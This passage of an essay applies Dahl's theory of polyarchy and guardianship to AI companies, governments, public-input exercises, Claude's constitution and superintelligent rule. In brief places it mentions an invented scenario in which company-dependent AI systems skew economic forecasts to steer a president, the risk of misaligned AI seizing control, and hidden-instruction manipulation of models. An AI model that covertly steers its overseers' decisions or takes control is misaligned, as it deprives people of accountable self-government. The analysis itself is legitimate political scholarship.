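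No single group won all of these contests, which is roughly what Dahl found in New Haven. But a few prominent disputes are not a fair sample, and these were all about the terms on which companies build, sell and use AI, not about whether they should build systems that far exceed human ability. Lindblom's argument offers one explanation. A government that wants investment, tax revenue and a lead over China has its own reasons to keep the companies building, without being asked. Government also influences the companies, since after what happened in June a company may hold back a model it expects the government to dislike, and a list of vetoes would show neither kind of restraint.

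AI could make such influence even harder to trace. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, a president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. A council that depends on one company's systems produces economic models that predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the president drops the idea. A researcher using Dahl's method would find no veto by the company.

### Competition without a vote

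Contestation, in Dahl's sense, means competing over who governs, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, staff and investors. A dissatisfied customer can switch to another chatbot, which gives the public some influence, but nobody outside the companies can vote out their leaders or require them to publish their plans. People who never buy the product, or who lose their jobs to it, have even less influence than customers. Dahl limited his 1971 scheme to national regimes, so its labels apply to an industry only by analogy, but a few powerful rivals and a public without a vote look closer to competitive oligarchy than to polyarchy.

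In *Polyarchy*, Dahl argued that the safest historical route to polyarchy ran through competitive oligarchy, because members of a small elite could learn to tolerate one another before the mass of citizens joined in. Britain took that route, and the politicians who widened the suffrage there could hope that the new voters would support them. But an AI company has no similar reason to offer the public a vote. Any pressure to include the public will probably have to come from legislatures, courts or the companies' own employees.

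Rivalry between the United States and China is even further from Dahl's idea. Each country limits what the other can do abroad, but neither gives the other's citizens any way to remove their government. The two Cold War superpowers checked each other for four decades, yet the Soviet Union remained a hegemony for most of that time. The rivalry can even weaken opposition at home, because leaders can present any restraint on AI as helping the enemy. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Even a detailed agreement would be a bargain between governments, and in a 1999 essay Dahl doubted that international organizations could be democratic at all.

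### Has the public delegated its authority or lost it?

Powerful private organizations do not by themselves make a country less of a polyarchy. In his 1984 lecture, Dahl suggested viewing polyarchy as a regime that distributes authority over public matters among many relatively independent organizations, including private ones. He worried that delegated authority would become alienated, so that the demos could no longer take it back in practice.

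The June withdrawal suggests that the US government can still take decisions about AI back from a company, but it is less clear that the public can take them back from the government. The Commerce Department acted through export controls, under a framework that Congress did not write. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Congress could still legislate and voters can replace the president, so this is not yet alienation, but voters cannot easily judge a veto without knowing the rules behind it.

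Governments can also lose authority through ordinary purchasing. An article on Lawfare's *Latest in Democracy & Elections* page argues that when a government depends on private AI, policymaking moves from Congress and the civil service to procurement contracts, with no public input. Suppose a welfare agency buys a system to assess claims. If its staff can examine and overrule the system's decisions and change suppliers, the agency has only delegated a task. But if it has dismissed the people who understood the work and no other supplier can take over, its legal right to cancel the contract is of little use.

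Cotra describes an extreme version in which the leading company's AI is so far ahead that only the same AI can defend the country against it. Law enforcement and the military would then depend entirely on the company they were supposed to control. The government could repeat its June order, but it would lose its own defenses by doing so.

### How likely is extreme concentration?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both assumptions holding would get an overall figure of about 12% from these cases. These figures do not include the chance that misaligned AI takes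 control.

More than half of the estimated risk involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

These figures mix nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, so the 23% deserves little weight as a measurement. The ordering of the routes is more useful because readers can examine the reasons for it. The events of June, when a government stopped a company, support one of those reasons. They also show why a head of government accounts for so much of the risk, since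 a president who can stop any company may also be able to direct one. In a comment on Cotra's essay, Linch considered partial or full nationalization much more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the executive branch controlling model releases and even the aims that developers train into the models.

### Should many people hold powerful AI, or only a few?

Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has named concentrated power and losing control of alignment as the two biggest risks facing AI, according to Revell (2026) in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, goes further, arguing that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-conscious company or a well-aligned AI. On this view, the United States prospered because its checks and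 balances did not depend on presidents being saints. Governments have also used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorists, to justify taking away more freedom than the threats warranted. The essay concedes that the technology is pushing toward concentrated power, because better AI has required ever larger data centers.

The opposing case is that some capabilities are too dangerous to spread. A person who can design a pathogen can do great harm without having to overcome any checks and balances. Open-weight models make the problem harder because no agency can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The June order worked only because Anthropic controlled access to its own models. If open-weight models stay three to seven months behind closed ones, a government that blocks a dangerous closed model gains a few months to prepare before a similar model is publicly available.

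In a simple calculation, increasing the number of holders of dangerous AI systems raises the risk of mass harm but lowers the risk that the holders seize power together. The calculation assumes that each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of using its system for mass harm and a 10% chance of joining an attempt to seize power, which succeeds only if all the holders join. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the holders as independent.

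| Holders | At least one causes mass harm in a year | All join an attempt to seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Practically zero |

On these assumptions, a handful of holders is much safer than either one or a thousand. People dispute the assumptions behind both columns. The first column assumes that the other holders cannot use their own AI to prevent the harm. That is too pessimistic about software flaws, which defenders can find and patch, but may be about right for a new disease. The second assumes that no one can control several holders at once, but five companies subject to the same president's orders may amount to one holder.

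It is also hard to keep a handful of developers evenly matched. Cotra points out that no one can easily engineer such equality, and that a close race leaves each company less time for safety work. She is more interested in two rules. One would require companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally, which would prevent a secret lead but would also spread the model's capabilities. The other would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that.

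The second rule seems better suited to the most dangerous systems, because it limits what their owners can do without giving everyone a copy. Both rules need a third party to check compliance. An inspector who answered only to the president would add to the power that worries pluralists most, so the inspector would also need to report to Congress, and companies would need to be able to challenge the inspector's orders in court.

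## Who should decide what values AI systems follow?

Requiring AI models to obey the law would leave most of their behavior undecided. No statute specifies how frankly a chatbot should discuss suicide, or how it should present the two sides of the abortion debate. For now, a few companies decide. Dahl wrote extensively about the more general question of whether people with special knowledge should make the decisions that seem too difficult or dangerous for everyone else. He called rule by such a minority "guardianship" and considered it the main rival to democracy.

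### The case for guardians

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile and drew from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) argued against rule by guardians using the example that best suited its supporters, decisions about nuclear weapons. Few decisions are as complex, and none could affect more people. True guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, by which Dahl meant the ability and the will to pursue the public good. Plato, Confucius and Lenin, whose party claimed to know the laws of history, all supported versions of guardianship. *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) gives one chapter to the case for guardianship and the next to Dahl's critique of it.

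Dahl conceded in *On Democracy* that guardians can accept that everyone's good counts equally and still maintain that they know best how to achieve it. They can argue that people who already trust doctors with their health and pilots with their lives could also trust experts with the government.

Dahl's opponents could make the same case about AI. The people who train a model can test what happens when they change its instructions, and few voters could predict the result. Users may prefer a chatbot that flatters them, so a popular vote could choose values that harm the voters. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, people could die before voters could correct the mistake at the next election.

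### Dahl's replies

Nuclear strategy raises moral questions, such as whether a country may threaten a war it would be wrong to fight, and when it ought to surrender. Dahl saw no reason to think the few officials who made nuclear policy were especially good at answering them. He suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

Dahl also doubted specialists' technical judgment. Specialists know one field and necessarily neglect others, and they rely on assumptions about how the world works that no science has tested. For example, when American planners decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics using little more than common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads.

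Dahl thought research on risk had exposed a further flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one nuclear strategy carries a 10% chance of a war that kills everyone in the country, while another carries a 40% chance of a war that kills a quarter of them. Both have an expected loss of 10% of the population (0.10 × 100% and 0.40 × 25%). Someone who cares most about avoiding war will choose the first, and someone who cares most about the country's survival will choose the second. Experts can improve the estimates, but they have no special authority on which risk to accept.

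The remaining question is whether the guardians would be virtuous. Dahl argued that the people would have given up their authority rather than delegated it, so they could take it back only by revolution. He cited Lord Acton on the corrupting effect of power and pointed to the record of authoritarian regimes, where subordinates tell rulers what they want to hear. None of these regimes had found a satisfactory way to choose guardians or to dismiss bad ones.

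Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects several of Dahl's arguments and replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true, but Dahl's position requires only that nobody is so much better at governing that the rest should hand over final control. Shaveko's point does not show that anyone is that much better.

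Most of these replies also apply to AI companies. An engineer's skill does not settle how a chatbot should weigh a user's privacy against the safety of someone the user has threatened. A company that earns more when people use its product longer also has a reason to prefer some answers. The reply about virtue applies less strongly, because governments can still overrule the companies.

### What would a democratic process require?

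Dahl set out five criteria for a democratic process. In Dahl's account, each is necessary if the members of an association are to be political equals:

- **Effective participation:** before the association adopts a policy, all members have equal and effective opportunities to make their views known to the others.
- **Voting equality:** every member has an equal and effective opportunity to vote, and all votes count equally.
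- **Enlightened understanding:** within reasonable limits of time, each member has equal and effective opportunities to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences.
- **Control of the agenda:** the members alone decide how matters reach the agenda and, if they choose, which ones do.
- **Inclusion:** all, or at any rate most, adult permanent residents have the rights that the other four criteria imply.

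Dahl's fourth criterion for democracy, control of the agenda, is the easiest to overlook. He imagined an association in which everyone may speak, learn and vote, but only on proposals approved by a committee of the largest property owners. The committee would block any vote it might lose.

These are standards for the democratic ideal rather than for polyarchy. Not every choice about AI needs a collective decision. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) would leave most choices to individual users. They think the case for a democratic process is strongest when a decision seriously affects third parties who cannot easily avoid its effects. By that test, users could choose how chatty their own assistant is, but not whether it helps them make a weapon.

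### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the public, proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Anthropic merged duplicates, reworded the popular proposals slightly and trained a research model on them. Anthropic decided what to do with the resulting clauses, and Ovadya and colleagues report that it later used one in training a model it released to the public.

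For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its existing Model Spec, which sets out the behavior it intends. It found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and it made some changes where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80% and says that the participants were originally from more than 50 countries. According to a summary by the reference site Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI chose the questions and made the final decisions. The 80% agreement is encouraging, but different questions could have produced a different figure.

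Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, for judging how much power such exercises transfer from a company or government to a democratic process:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company or government decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by rules set in advance |
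| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Starts automatically under conditions set in advance, and binds |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such processes take place |

They place Collective Constitutional AI at L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. OpenAI's survey also seems to belong at L1. Neither company gave up any control, and guardians could hold the same surveys while still making every decision themselves.

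A higher level is not always more democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts that part of its work at L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess a process's quality separately from its level, for instance asking whether participants are representative and well informed. They warn against binding an organization to the results of a bad process. L5 is the closest level to Dahl's control of the agenda, and none of the AI exercises comes near it.

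### Letting AI agents speak for people

People would soon tire of being consulted if a company wanted public input on every difficult decision. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a possible solution in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI, the Policy Writer, drafts the group's policy and revises it during the discussion.

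The 746 participants were Americans recruited online. Each took part, in random order, in three processes that divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, an AI agent represented the participant. In another, the participant joined the discussion directly, alongside four AI agents playing other people. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a 10-point scale was 6.9 with an agent, 7.6 in direct discussion and 6.1 with the single AI, so agents closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues calculate that agents closed 68% of the gap, but they base that figure on a separate questionnaire.

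Measured against Dahl's criteria, the process with agents does less well than these ratings suggest.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effective participation | Partly met | Everyone briefed an agent, but nobody could step in once the discussion had begun |
| Voting equality | Not met | Nobody voted; an AI wrote the budget, and some agents could have more influence than others |
| Enlightened understanding | Partly met | People changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points, which does not show that they understood the issues better |
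| Control of the agenda | Not met | The researchers chose the topics and the priorities |
| Inclusion | Partly met | Quotas reflected the US population by age, gender, race and political affiliation; people elsewhere had no part |

This was an experiment, and no company or government had promised to adopt the budgets. The scores matter if someone uses the same design to make real decisions.

The evidence on unequal influence comes from 5,947 further discussions in which AI also played the people being represented. Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what each simulated person wanted. For example, if a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a match of 80 out of 100. Agents had more influence when their instructions told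 them to write at greater length, cooperate less or state exact figures, and when they spoke later. Influence also varied by model, with Claude Opus 5 the most influential of the five tested and Mistral Large the least.

When AI agents speak for participants, someone with a better model or a cleverer prompt could get something close to a second ballot, an advantage that a better lawyer does not give a voter. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets as a partial remedy but have not tested them. They also recommend using agents to amplify human participation rather than replace it.

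### Should language models settle public decisions?

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, mainly because the losers need grounds to accept the result. In a majority vote, anyone can see how the votes produced the outcome. When a language model reads thousands of opinions and writes a compromise, the losers cannot inspect the steps or reliably repeat them, and they cannot rule out that the model was biased or that somebody manipulated it with a hidden instruction.

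Lazar and Manuali also doubt that apparent consensus is worth much. People may approve a statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement, and most experiments ask about issues in which participants have little at stake. The work on pluralistic agents gives this worry some support. When the agents wrote policy statements in ordinary language, they agreed at the earliest possible round in each of 1,000 discussions. Anthis and colleagues switched from policy statements to budgets because a fixed sum forces people to disagree.

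Citizens who send agents in their place also lose what they would gain by taking part. They do not meet their opponents, so they miss the chance to change their opponents' minds or their own. Dahl made a similar point against rule by guardians, arguing that people develop moral responsibility by governing themselves, including by making mistakes.

Some of Lazar and Manuali's objections concern the limits of models available in 2024, such as their poor summaries of long documents, and these objections will weaken as models improve. The objection about losers would remain even if a model were perfectly fair, because the losers would have only its maker's word that it was. Lazar and Manuali see a place for language models in the informal debate around elections and legislation, where the models could translate, explain policies or help people find reliable information. A legislature could also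 use one to summarize public comments, if people could check the summary and elected members still voted.

### A constitution written by a company

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should think and act. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, wrote most of it. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher there, wrote significant parts, and several colleagues contributed. Anthropic did not put the text to a public vote.

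Claude's constitution forbids it to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should refuse much as a soldier or official might. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people involved are using fair means, such as winning elections, or fraud and coercion. It should also consider whether courts and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude must never help with the most extreme attempts to seize control.

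Anthropic has written rules against unaccountable power without being accountable to the public for them. The constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making the final say on safety on the grounds that current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude, not that the company has the wisdom of a guardian. This defense is reasonable as long as a legislature could still assign that responsibility to someone else. But Anthropic also trains Claude to enforce the rules that Anthropic itself must obey, so outsiders need some way to check the training.

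### Would a superintelligence make a better guardian?

Dahl's replies were about human guardians. *AI vs. Democracy* (Damnjanović, 2025), one of the few works on AI to build on Dahl's theory, considers a superintelligent guardian. Damnjanović argues that a superintelligence would know so much more than people that most of Dahl's arguments against guardianship would no longer hold. She asks why a superintelligence would let us take part in political decisions when we do not let children do so. She calls the subject speculative but thinks it is useful for testing the case for democracy.

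She is right about one of Dahl's premises. Dahl argued that no adults are so definitely better qualified than others that they should have complete and final authority. A superintelligence would be definitely better qualified than any adult, at least in knowledge. Rost (2026) likewise notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligence might appear to meet the standard of knowledge that Dahl thought no human group could reach.

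But Dahl's case against guardianship rested only partly on knowledge. Even if a superintelligence could calculate the exact odds of each nuclear strategy, people would still have to decide which risk they preferred to run. Its intelligence also wouldn't settle whose interests count. Dahl's principle of intrinsic equality, that each person's good matters as much as anyone else's, is a moral judgment that doesn't depend on people being equally intelligent. A superintelligence could accept this principle and still claim to serve everyone best, so the principle alone doesn't defeat guardianship. But the superintelligence would have to show that it was serving everyone, and people might be unable to check.

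Rost draws on several political philosophers to develop this difficulty. David Estlund holds that expertise does not entitle anyone to rule. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. Joseph Raz's view is more favorable to guardians, since it treats an authority as legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people could accept an AI's commands without following its reasoning, but they would have to be able to judge its record. Otherwise they would be relying on the AI's alignment, just as people ruled by Plato's guardians were supposed to rely on the guardians' virtue.

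The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks. Parents' authority ends when the child grows up, and courts can remove it earlier. Dahl asked whether adults were competent enough to take part in government. Adults who meet that standard still meet it when something more competent comes along, just as people remained fit to run their own lives after computers surpassed them at chess.

Voters could still follow a superintelligence's advice for decades and benefit greatly. They would be delegating work to an expert while keeping their authority, as long as they could reject the advice and understood enough to know when they should. Understanding enough is the harder condition to meet, so Damnjanović's argument is a bigger problem for Dahl's third criterion, enlightened understanding, than for his reasons for wanting people to govern themselves.

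### Could AI systems join the demos?

Damnjanović also asks whether AI systems with human-level general intelligence should be able to vote. Democracies exclude children as not yet competent, but she points out that this may be because children are emotionally immature, not because they lack intelligence, so passing an intelligence test might not qualify an AI. Consciousness or the capacity to feel might matter too. On a practical level, it is unclear which country a piece of software would be a citizen of, or whether each of its copies would get a vote.

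The ease of copying AI systems seems to be the most serious obstacle to giving them the vote. In a country with 100 million human voters, a company that could run 101 million copies of its model could win every election if each copy had a vote and they all voted alike. Voting equality works partly because nobody can create voters overnight or train them to support a party. Damnjanović raises a related doubt about whether a system whose choices depend on its programming could choose autonomously. Upbringing shapes people's choices too, but no single company controls the upbringing of half the electorate.

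Dahl's work also offers an argument for including AI systems in the demos. He wrote his principle of equality for human beings, but he defended inclusion because governments neglect the interests of those who have no voice. He quoted John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1861 whether Parliament ever looked at a question through the eyes of a working man. If some AI systems had interests of their own, a demos made up only of humans would probably neglect them in the same way. A legislature could protect those interests without giving each copy of a system a vote, for example by appointing someone to speak for them, as courts do for children. By Mill's standard, that would be poor protection, since he thought people were safe only when they could defend themselves.
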